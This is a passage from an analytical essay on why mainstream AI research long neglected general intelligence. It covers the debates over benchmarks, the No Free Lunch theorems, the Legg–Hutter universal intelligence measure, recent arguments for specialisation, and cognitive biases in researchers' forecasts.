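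Wang objected to fixed tests on principle. Once people know the problems, he argued, someone can design a program that does well on them and can do nothing else. IQ tests make some sense for children because children start with similar abilities, so what they can do at a given age shows how fast they have learned. Programs start with different abilities, and a good score may reflect what the programmer put in. Wang therefore wanted to measure how far and how quickly a system's abilities change with experience.

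He was right that a benchmark score is not a measure of general intelligence, as Deep Blue's victory at chess had shown. But mainstream researchers could accept this and still use benchmarks to check whether their speech recognisers were improving. Measuring how well a system learns was a good idea, but AGI researchers had not turned it into an agreed test. Wang's guide still says that there is no consensus on how to evaluate an AGI. Without one, his colleagues had no good way to tell which of their designs was most advanced, or whether any of them was making progress.

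Some researchers still argue for specific goals, although AGI has become a common aim. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI worsens problems such as bad science, and that researchers should state their engineering and social goals more precisely.

### Useful results

AGI advocates accepted that narrow systems were useful. Wang called mainstream work sound and valuable, and agreed that the most efficient solution to a problem is almost always one designed for that problem. Pennachin and Goertzel conceded that several of the AGI projects in their own book had "demonstrated practical value in various specialized domains", but that none had been "terribly successful yet, in AGI terms".

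In 2007, Wang and Goertzel answered the objection that general-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones. By a general-purpose system, they meant one that "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". A new system of that kind might well do worse than a specialised program, as a bright child would do worse than an accountant at filling in tax forms. Wang proposed building a general-purpose child and letting it grow into a special-purpose adult. Because it would learn its expertise, it could revise what it knew when a new problem was similar but not identical to an old one, which a program with built-in expertise could not do.

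This explains well why people might want general AI, but in 2007 nobody had built a machine that could learn like a child. A postal service that needed to sort letters could buy a digit reader that worked or wait for a system that might one day learn to read digits. Wang noted that Alan Turing had proposed such a machine in 1950, and argued that engineers had not explored the idea enough. He may have been right, but a researcher choosing a project could also see that the idea had not produced a working system in more than fifty years. Even Brooks, who disliked the retreat into subproblems, had his greatest commercial success with a narrow machine, the Roomba robot vacuum. iRobot, the company he co-founded, sold millions of them.

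The charge that AGI research was "not fruitful" was accurate when Wang and Goertzel replied to it. Pennachin and Goertzel explained that most projects were at an early stage of engineering and some existed only as designs. This is a reasonable excuse for a small group with little money, but it also means that their claims rested on plans.

Goertzel made a better argument in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), published in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading mainstream journal. According to Proulx's (2007) summary, he compared AGI with gene therapy, quantum computing and the search for a unified theory of physics. Scientists took these seriously even though results might be decades away, so he saw no reason to keep AGI at the margins of AI. The comparison justifies having some people work on AGI and giving them posts and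 journal space. It doesn't show that most of the field should have joined them, since most physicists weren't working on unified theories either.

### The cost of earlier promises

Wang regretted the turn to narrow problems, but he explained it much as its defenders did. He wrote in 2006 that the excitement of the early years had led to "ungrounded hype and failed predictions", and that the field had moved to more manageable problems as a result. Citing Hearst and Hirsh's *AI's greatest trends and controversies* (2000), he added that many researchers saw the change as a sign of maturity.

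Hearst and Hirsh asked people who were involved in AI's formative years to describe the field's most notable trend or controversy in a few paragraphs. The 23 contributors included McCarthy, Simon (Newell's old collaborator) and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had attacked and ridiculed AI's promises since the 1960s. Some of the others had made those promises, so the group was well placed to discuss their effects. However, short statements from invited veterans don't show how many working researchers thought the field had matured.

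New promises kept coming. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that a "singularity", a period of runaway technological change, would arrive in about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045. He expected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The world was already spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computing, which at that price would buy 10²⁵ computations per second. He projected such figures forward and combined them with a guess about how much machine computation would cause a great disruption.

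The calculation covers only hardware, and somebody would still have to find the right programs. Kurzweil expected researchers to get them by scanning human brains and studying the copies. McDermott replied in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). According to Proulx, he objected that Kurzweil had given no proof that a singularity was coming, that people would not understand intelligence just by scanning a brain into a computer, and that it was unrealistic to expect machines to increase their abilities without limit. Kurzweil's scanned brain resembles the version II that McDermott mocked in 1976, because it would solve the hard part of the problem but nobody has built it.

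Goertzel agreed with Kurzweil that the subject was important but thought he was overconfident about dates. He wanted forecasts to come with confidence intervals, and preferred to describe several possible futures, including one in which AGI research reached a dead end. As an alternative to scanning brains, he suggested that programmers could put talking parrots into Second Life, an online virtual world, where the parrots could learn language from thousands of human players. He thought people might achieve AGI within their lifetimes.

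This largely answers the objection that AGI is "nothing but hype". Goertzel and Pennachin had told readers at the start of their book that AGI was not a mature field, and Wang had his own theory and a program that people could inspect. People who were only selling something would not usually do either. Hype was also not limited to general AI. Companies had oversold expert systems too, and the list of setbacks that A Medley of Potpourri reposted begins with the failure of machine translation in 1966. A researcher could distrust large promises about any kind of AI and still work on general intelligence, making only modest promises about it.

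The answer was less reassuring to a researcher who worried about being taken for a crank. Colleagues and journalists were more likely to have heard of Kurzweil than of Goertzel's confidence intervals, and anyone who took up AGI would share the blame if Kurzweil's predicted dates passed without result.

Brooks explained in 2017 why promises about general AI are hard to check. He imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. After seeing it play music, show films and display his *Principia*, Newton would have no idea what it couldn't do. He might suppose it would run forever without charging, or that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks argued that people who talk about a distant AGI are in the same position, because nobody knows how to build one or what its limits would be. When he doubted a claim about AGI, people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be, and no evidence could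 refute that.

Brooks thought that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again, but that they were probably underestimating its long-term effects. He was applying a saying of the futurist Roy Amara, that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His main example was GPS. The American military began launching its satellites in 1978 so that it could place bombs precisely. The system was slow to meet expectations and was nearly cancelled again and again, and the military did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. By 2017 GPS guided aircraft, helped to synchronise the American electricity grid, and showed Brooks which side of the street he had run along.

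The example of GPS is a reason to doubt that broken promises alone justify abandoning a goal. But in its bad years, its defenders could point to satellites in orbit and a positioning method that engineers understood, while AGI researchers had nothing comparable in 2007.

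## The case that general intelligence is the wrong target

Some critics object to general intelligence as a goal. They argue that no system can be good at everything, because whatever makes it better at some problems makes it worse at others. If they are right, specialised systems would be the only realistic aim, and the better one, whether in 1995 or at any later date. Researchers also had practical reasons to work on something else, since they had no theory of general intelligence and no way to measure progress towards it, but a breakthrough could have removed those reasons.

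### The No Free Lunch theorem

Critics who want a mathematical basis for this objection usually cite the No Free Lunch theorems. David Wolpert proved the first, about learning from examples, in 1996. He and William Macready proved a counterpart for search problems in 1997. Roughly, the theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average.

Suppose a program has to learn whether the correct answer is yes or no for each of two inputs, A and B. It sees the answer for A and must guess the answer for B. It can guess the same answer as A's, guess the opposite, always guess yes, or always guess no.

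| Correct answers for A and B | Guess the same as A | Guess the opposite of A | Always guess yes | Always guess no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes, no | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| no, yes | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| no, no | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Each strategy is right in exactly two of the four cases. Seeing A's answer doesn't help, because it leaves two cases, and B's answer is yes in one and no in the other. More data doesn't help either. With ten inputs there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and after a program has seen nine of the answers, two sets remain, one where the last answer is yes and one where it is no. Any strategy for predicting the last answer will be right for 512 of the 1,024 sets.

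Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, report that people regularly use these theorems to argue that each problem needs its own specially designed method. But the example above covers only one tiny domain, and the program still can't beat chance. The digit reader that trained on 60,000 labelled pictures also does no better than random guessing when its results are averaged over every possible way of labelling the remaining pictures. It works in practice because pictures that look alike usually show the same digit, so the possible labellings are far from equally likely.

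The theorem therefore counts against narrow learning systems as much as general ones, if it counts against either. Someone who builds a digit reader assumes that handwriting has patterns, while someone who wants a general learner assumes that handwriting, speech and chess share some kinds of pattern. The second assumption is bolder, but only evidence about real problems can show whether it is true.

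Wolpert doesn't think real problems are evenly spread either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the even spread as a tool for proving other results. He concludes that a method does well only to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. He imagines two scientists who test the same set of favourite learning methods on held-back data. One picks the method that did best, and the other picks the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well. Yet nobody would choose the method that tested worst, and Wolpert infers that scientists share an assumption about the world that none of them has managed to write down. Mainstream researchers relied on the same assumption whenever they ranked programs by a hidden test.

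Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems. The set must be "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling which output belongs to which input in any of its problems always produces another problem in the set. Suppose, for example, that the problem is to find the highest point on a map. Shuffling the heights on a real map produces a jumble of spikes unlike any landscape on Earth, so the set of real landscapes fails the condition. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

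### Do different problems have anything in common?

Showing that real problems are unevenly spread is not enough to justify a general learner. Wolpert points out that nobody can choose a method from that fact alone, and problems could be spread in a way that makes every method people like perform badly. Advocates of generality also need to say what real problems have in common. They usually answer that real problems are simple, in a sense that mathematicians can define.

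The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A long series of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because there is usually no shorter way to describe it than to list every toss. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits is at most 1 in 524,288. A problem drawn uniformly at random from all possible problems therefore almost certainly has no pattern for any learner to find.

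Goldblum and colleagues found that they could compress real data a great deal. They then tested a convolutional network, a type of neural network built for images, on tables of figures from unrelated fields, such as records of airline delays and of which links people click. They turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, but the network still performed well on these pictures, where the neighbours were arbitrary. The researchers attribute almost all of its success to a bias towards simple explanations, which is useful for both photographs and flight records.

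They also answered the argument that a human expert must choose the right specialised method for each job. The expert and the methods together form one general learner, and a computer can do the choosing. If it tests 100 million methods on 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that the chosen method's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples.

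Wolpert reasonably replies to such arguments that a preference for simplicity is one more assumption about the world. The theorem still holds mathematically, but his reply doesn't save the objection to general AI, because the experiments are evidence that the assumption holds for a range of real problems. How far it holds is still open, and Goldblum and colleagues themselves list simple problems with a recursive structure on which transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do badly.

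### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already used simplicity to define general intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- Υ(π), read "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence of the agent π. An agent is any rule that looks at everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
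- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, again depending on what has happened so far.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, measured in bits on some chosen computer called the reference machine.
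- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

The weights give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but its fifth is 58. Both answers fit the data. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler, and Legg and Hutter count this preference as part of intelligence.

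The weights also put specialists at a disadvantage. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. An agent that is perfect in the 30-bit environment and useless in all others scores about a billionth. An agent that gets half the available reward in the 10-bit environment scores 1/2,048 from that alone, more than 500,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because the program can pick up some regularity in almost any environment.

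They briefly answered the No Free Lunch objection by pointing out that their environments are not equally likely. But they allowed that someone might one day prove a different theorem that limits how well any real machine can score.

Nobody can calculate Υ, the universal intelligence score, for a real machine, because no program can work out the complexity K of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the score also depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex. An agent could therefore get a high score by doing very well on tiny puzzles, even if it failed at everything as complicated as an office job. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial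 Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

The most damaging criticism came from a paper Hutter co-wrote, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which showed that an agent's score depends heavily on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter chose a machine that gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed routine, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On that machine, an agent that blindly follows the routine scores close to the maximum. A suitable machine can be chosen to do the same for any routine that a computer can carry out. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed and that has the maximum score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter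 concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless somebody finds a natural reference machine, and nobody had. Legg and Hutter had recognised in 2007 that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent ones if the machine was simple.

The formula is therefore no use for ranking actual systems. But it shows that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that an agent can have a lot of it without being the best at anything. The definition requires only good results over a wide range, so the fact that no system is good at everything is not an objection to it.

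### What a system can do and what it can learn to do

A critic can accept all this and still ask why anyone would want a general system when a special-purpose one does each job better. Wang conceded that a conventional program will always give better answers than an intelligent system when people know how to solve a problem exactly and have the computing power to do it. Intelligence, as he defined it, is for problems where they lack the exact method or the computing power.

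He then distinguished what a system can do from what it can learn to do, and treated only the second as a sign of intelligence. Ordinary software does many things perfectly, but because it learns little or nothing, people don't consider it intelligent.

One program can do a job better than another but be worse at improving. Suppose two programs check tax returns. Accountants and programmers wrote the first, which is right 99 per cent of the time. The second learns from returns that inspectors have corrected, and so far it is right 80 per cent of the time. Any tax office would buy the first. But if parliament rewrites the tax code, the first program will make mistakes until its programmers revise it, while the second will start to improve with the next batch of corrections.

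This is a good answer for work that changes or that nobody foresaw, but a poor one for unchanging work such as reading postcodes. It also proves less about narrow AI than Wang wanted. By the 1990s many narrow systems could learn too. A digit reader could adjust to new handwriting if someone gave it fresh examples, though it couldn't learn to check tax returns. Narrow and general systems therefore differ by degree, in how much they can learn.

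### Are people general?

Critics have revived the objection of principle now that large companies openly pursue AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that even human intelligence is not general. They write that people are good at what their ancestors needed to survive and can't see how much lies outside that range. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, who they say seems good at chess only because other people are worse. He is not good compared with a computer, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very difficult.

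Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had rejected this argument in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men objected that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis and Musk call the brain general because, like a computer, it could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can manage only a tiny fraction of possible tasks.

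Both points are right about different things, and AGI advocates had accepted the second long before. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, treats it as agreed that no real system has unlimited generality and that each will learn some things too slowly. He compares AGI to life, which biologists study without an exact definition. If AGI means doing well at most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, it doesn't matter whether people are general in an absolute sense, because a machine that matched them would have all the consequences that advocates hope for and others fear.

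Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as intelligence that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. This goal is at least as ambitious as AGI, and close to what Wang proposed in 2006 with his general-purpose child. They reject other definitions of AGI partly because nobody can assess them, yet admit that they have not said which tasks count as useful. Their argument is really about how to build a very capable system. They would build specialists and, where necessary, have engineers combine them.

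Goldfeder and colleagues' main argument against general intelligence as a target is that computing power is limited. A system with a fixed amount can spend it all on one task or divide it among many, and if it divides it among infinitely many, each gets almost nothing. But nobody has proposed training a system on infinitely many tasks, and the argument doesn't account for how learning one task can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. It does harm when the tasks compete for space in the network or require opposite changes to its connections. Whether it helps or harms depends on the tasks, so the argument can't be settled in general.

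### Evidence from proteins and pictures

Protein science is the critics' favourite example. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to know the shape because much of what a protein does depends on it. DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shape from the chain. It chose the network and the training for this one purpose, and AlphaFold was far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system that also had to fold laundry would do worse at proteins unless it developed specialised parts, but they don't report testing such a system against AlphaFold.

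That prediction also makes a large exception. Some language models already send each piece of text through only a few of their internal sections, and different sections come to handle different material. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as a success for specialisation, but a user who gets help with both chemistry and French from one such model could just as reasonably call it general.

Specialised systems can also be better at their own tasks without making a general system pointless. A general system that needed to know a protein's shape could run AlphaFold and use the answer, much as the hands in Wang's analogy pick up a tool.

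Goldblum and colleagues did compare a more general system with specialised ones, though on a small scale. GoogLeNet, a small image-recognition network, does well when there are few training pictures and poorly on a very large collection. ViT, a bigger network, has the opposite strengths. They blended the two networks' outputs and added a penalty for relying on the bigger one, so that the blend would use it only when the data justified doing so. The blend did well on both small and large collections. Being more general did not make it less accurate here, although both tasks were image recognition and the blend needed the computing power of two networks.

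### AGI as a research goal

A goal can be achievable and still be a bad guide for research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make this argument without relying on any theorem. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly suppose that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: when the goal is vague, researchers can present almost any result as progress.
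- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat choices about what is worth doing as purely technical. The Legg–Hutter measure is one of the examples.
- Goal lottery: a goal wins because of money, fashion or luck, whatever its merits.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalised exclusion: experts in other fields, and the communities that the technology will affect, have no say in its goals.

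Definitions of AGI can differ widely. In December 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's public definition doesn't mention profits.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that some conceptions of AGI conflict with good engineering. Engineers test a product under the conditions in which people will normally use it, but a system advertised as able to act in any environment has no normal conditions to test.

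This is a serious problem for anyone who has to certify such a system. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a random sample of environments. Such a sample can give a good estimate of average performance, but it is much worse at ruling out rare failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random tests in a row, and even a perfect record is evidence only about the kinds of task in the sample. A hospital can test a general model on one intended job, as it would a narrow model, but its staff may then use the general model for something else. The objection is therefore stronger against selling a general system for every purpose than against doing research on one.

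Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, more variety in goals and methods, and a wider range of people choosing them. They say they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI, such as a scale of levels like the one for self-driving cars, would be enough. But they reject this approach because they think a single grand goal conflicts with variety, and the term is now too hyped for careful definitions to fix.

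They criticise a field in which AGI attracts enormous sums, so their case has different implications for the 1990s, when hardly anyone worked on AGI. Their example of a goal lottery is the neglect of deep learning for several decades, partly through "gatekeeping", while industry invested in expert systems. A field that valued variety in 1995 would have kept most of its narrow projects but also included a few more people like Wang.

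## The case that the preference was a cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement. A weather forecaster who wrongly predicts rain one day isn't necessarily biased, but is if he predicts too much rain year after year, whatever the instruments show. People who blame a bias for the neglect of general AI are therefore claiming not only that researchers were wrong, but that some habit of thought pushed them away from the subject and would have done so even if the evidence for it had been better.

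AGI advocates were suggesting something like this by the early 2000s, though they seldom used psychological terms. Many of those terms come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and from commentators who wrote afterwards. Yudkowsky contributed a design to Pennachin and Goertzel's book and later became known for warning that AGI could be catastrophic.

### What the advocates said

Goertzel made this case to mainstream researchers in 2007, in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. He blamed AI's cycles of growth and decline partly on promises that researchers could not keep, and partly on the difficulty of modelling basic human abilities such as perception. He thought this history had made the field more conservative than physics, gene therapy or quantum computing. According to Proulx, he also considered progress on AGI in the near future reasonably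 likely. On this view, researchers had become too cautious after promising too much.

Pennachin and Goertzel described Japan's Fifth Generation project as an attempt to put all the pieces of intelligence together, and thought it was doomed because it was pure engineering with no theory of mind behind it. They wrote that much of the field had "learned the wrong lessons", concluding that integrated general AI was a bad idea when it should have concluded that such AI needed a sound theory.

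One failed project can't show which lesson is right. Somebody would have had to run a similar project with a good theory and compare the results. But sceptics gave the lack of a good theory as their reason for not starting, so Pennachin and Goertzel's diagnosis supports Ginsberg's view that whole systems were premature about as well as it supports their own.

Goertzel gave a fuller account in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fifteen years earlier, he said, it would have been "very, very edgy" to mention AGI or human-level AI in a university seminar. Speakers had to talk about something practical and short-term, though in the bar afterwards they could talk about AGI "in the same breath as time travel". He said that people have to take a subject seriously once there is big money in it, and that he had seen the same thing happen to research on extending human life.

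This account is mostly about embarrassment and money, and has little to do with errors of reasoning. Some of what he said also counts against blaming past failures. He thought Americans greatly exaggerate the AI winters. In his view, US military spending rose and fell, but papers and ideas grew fairly steadily from the 1950s on. He took his 1989 doctorate in mathematics rather than AI because academic AI was then mostly rule-based systems, which he found boring. He also thought it stupid to suppose that people could type in all the knowledge a program would need. That objection is to the method, and it applies equally to Cyc, which aimed at general AI.

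The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to a psychological explanation in *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggested that AI's history might have left a "residual cultural effect" that made many mainstream researchers "reluctant to align themselves with over-grand ambition". The programmer Ciro Santilli, who cites this passage, makes the stronger claim that the AI winters left researchers very afraid even to try.

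### Vivid failures

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the letter K is more likely to come first or third in an English word. K is more common in third place, but most people said first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of.

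If AI researchers had the same habit, they would have overestimated how often ambitious projects fail, because a national humiliation like the Lighthill report is easier to remember than a dozen minor disappointments. The effect should also have been strongest in people who had lived through an AI winter.

Nobody appears to have tested this on AI researchers. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) applied research on bias to threats to humanity, and Roy-Stang and Davies's *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025) extended this to AI. The second paper mainly concerns how people judge AI's risks, and it proposes experiments for others to carry out. In one, researchers would ask people when they first and last heard about advanced AI, and how positive or negative each occasion was. If those two occasions predicted people's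 present views better than the ones in between, memory would be distorting their judgement. Somebody could have run a similar experiment on researchers who entered the field just before and just after the collapse of 1987.

Some evidence also counts against the availability explanation. Pennachin and Goertzel remarked that few people mentioned the Fifth Generation project any more, which is odd if the memory was vivid enough to frighten a whole field. Expert systems failed too, yet researchers changed their methods and went on building narrow systems. A defender of the explanation could say that the failures of general AI were worse because the promises had been bigger, but that would attribute the preference mostly to shame rather than availability.

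It is often right to be influenced by past failures. Roy-Stang and Davies warn about the opposite error, base rate neglect, in which people judging a project's chances give too little weight to how often similar projects have succeeded.

Suppose ten attempts at general AI have all failed. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next attempt a 1 in 12 chance. The same reasoning gives about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the next twenty attempts will succeed. The figures are invented, and real projects are less alike than the rule assumes. But a record of failure can give a researcher good reason not to join the next project without giving the field good reason to have no such projects at all.

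### Straight lines

Ray Kurzweil accused sceptics of a different mistake. He argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that people expect technology to keep improving at its present pace, when it actually improves exponentially. Psychologists found such a tendency in the 1970s, when they showed people figures for an imaginary pollution index that was growing exponentially. Most people badly underestimated its later values.

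The error can be enormous. If something doubles every year and has grown from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, a person who expects it to keep rising by 4 a year will predict 48 in ten years' time, when the correct figure is 8,192.

A later essay, *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*, makes the related argument that experts lean towards the average of their own working experience and adjust too slowly when the pace changes. That would make AI researchers late to notice a speed-up, but this is a commentator's opinion, not an experimental finding.

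Kurzweil was right that computing power was growing exponentially, but researchers had no measure of progress towards general AI itself that they could extrapolate. Exponential growth in hardware can also produce linear progress. In Lighthill's chess example, looking one move further ahead takes thirty times as much computation. If computers double in speed every two years, they need almost ten years to become thirty times faster. A program that relied on searching every possible sequence of moves would therefore look about one move further ahead each decade, and a researcher who expected it to keep improving at that pace would be right.

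### Judging by absurdity

Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) is about people who reject an idea because it sounds ridiculous. He related this to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, so that anything unfamiliar seems improbable. His examples were eggs unscrambling themselves, water flowing upward, the dead coming back to life, and machines thinking.

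He did not think this was always a mistake, since most objects do fall when dropped. It becomes a bias when people know something about the underlying laws that should override their first impression, as with a helium balloon. It also fails over long periods, because everyday life changes so much in fifty years that an accurate description of the future would usually have sounded absurd at the start. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge over selling shares in his company. Prosecutors called it "absurd" to say that people would be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years.

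The researchers who compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine may have mistaken something that only seemed impossible for something that physics forbids. A perpetual motion machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, but no known law of physics rules out AGI.

Yudkowsky also claimed that over the last few centuries people who cried "Absurd!" at predictions did worse than if they had said "I don't know". A reader objected that he was considering only the absurd things that had happened. Another pointed out that how badly scoffers do depends on how confident they are. Suppose that ten predictions sound absurd and one comes true. A sceptic who gave each a 1 per cent chance gave that outcome a probability of 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.9 per cent. Somebody who said "I don't know", and gave each an even chance, gave it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, so the sceptic did about nine times better.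 But a sceptic who gave each prediction one chance in 10,000 would have done about ten times worse than the person who said "I don't know".

So it matters whether mainstream researchers thought AGI unlikely to arrive soon or refused to consider it at all. Legg's story of scornful job applicants doesn't include how likely they thought AGI was. The absurdity bias would lead to scorn, but people with good reasons for an opinion can be scornful too.

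### How hard the work feels

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the most detailed account of how AI researchers might misjudge the distance to AGI. Yudkowsky was arguing against people who thought it was too early to work on AGI safety, but his argument also applies to those who thought it was too early to build AGI.

Yudkowsky wrote that when the heads of AI laboratories explained in popular articles why AGI was decades off, they usually gave some combination of three reasons: they didn't know how to build it with present tools, they knew how much work it took to get even modest results, and they worked with AI systems every day and saw how stupid they were. He concluded that they were reporting how far off AGI felt with the tools they had. Psychologists call this mistake attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with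 an easier one without noticing.

How hard the work feels is a poor guide to progress because tools improve. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years pass before one graduate student can do in a week anything that the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. But researchers at the frontier move on to whatever is now barely possible, so their work feels about as hard as ever, even as the field advances.

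He gave two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky chose these stories from technologies that arrived early. As he conceded, people also said that flight was decades away when it really was. If a problem feels equally difficult two years and fifty years before it is solved, a researcher can infer almost nothing about the date from that feeling, and someone who relies on it should be very uncertain. That uncertainty is no reason to think that AGI was close in 1995. Optimists have the same problem, because an AGI researcher who feels that a project is going well is relying on a similar feeling.

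Yudkowsky tried an informal test. At a conference where most of a panel of eminent AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other named pronoun puzzles like Winograd's story of the committee and the permit, on which programs were getting 50 to 60 per cent right, and said that none would reach 80 or 90 per cent. Within about six weeks, a paper reported scores of up to 70 per cent. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had not based its view of AGI on any worked-out model of progress. He may have been right, but the puzzle forecast had not yet been proved wrong when he wrote, and experts who hesitate before answering a hard question in public aren't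 necessarily biased.

Better evidence comes from a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave the same chance within 121 years. The questions are very similar, and Yudkowsky thought the gap showed that people were giving the answers they felt others expected. But readers who knew the survey pointed out that the second group had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, and might have given a later final date to stay consistent with those estimates.

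On either explanation, AI researchers' long-range forecasts depended heavily on how the question was framed. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on their judgement of general AI, and it is evidence that their forecasts were unreliable, though it can't show whether the dates they gave were too late or too early.

Yudkowsky also described a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10 per cent of the time. Everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

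If AI researchers were in this position, many would have been more open to general AI in private than in public. Goertzel's memory of the seminar and the bar fits this, but people who discuss AGI alongside time travel may not believe in either. Someone could have tested this by asking researchers anonymously what they thought and what they supposed their colleagues thought, then comparing the answers.

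### The AI effect

AI enthusiasts have long complained about the AI effect, in which people stop thinking a task requires intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. It resembles hindsight bias, the well-established tendency to feel that an outcome was obvious all along once we know it. If the AI effect influenced AI researchers, they would have stopped counting each task they solved as one that requires intelligence, and the field would always have seemed to be at the beginning.

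Yudkowsky thought the complaint overlooked that people can be right to decide, after a program succeeds at a task, that the task never needed general intelligence. Suppose people believe that ten tasks need general intelligence, and they are wrong about two of them. Programs without general intelligence will be able to do only those two, so anyone who concludes after each success that the task didn't need it will be right both times. In Yudkowsky's view, people mostly learned from Deep Blue that a machine could play superb chess using techniques that were hard to apply to anything else.

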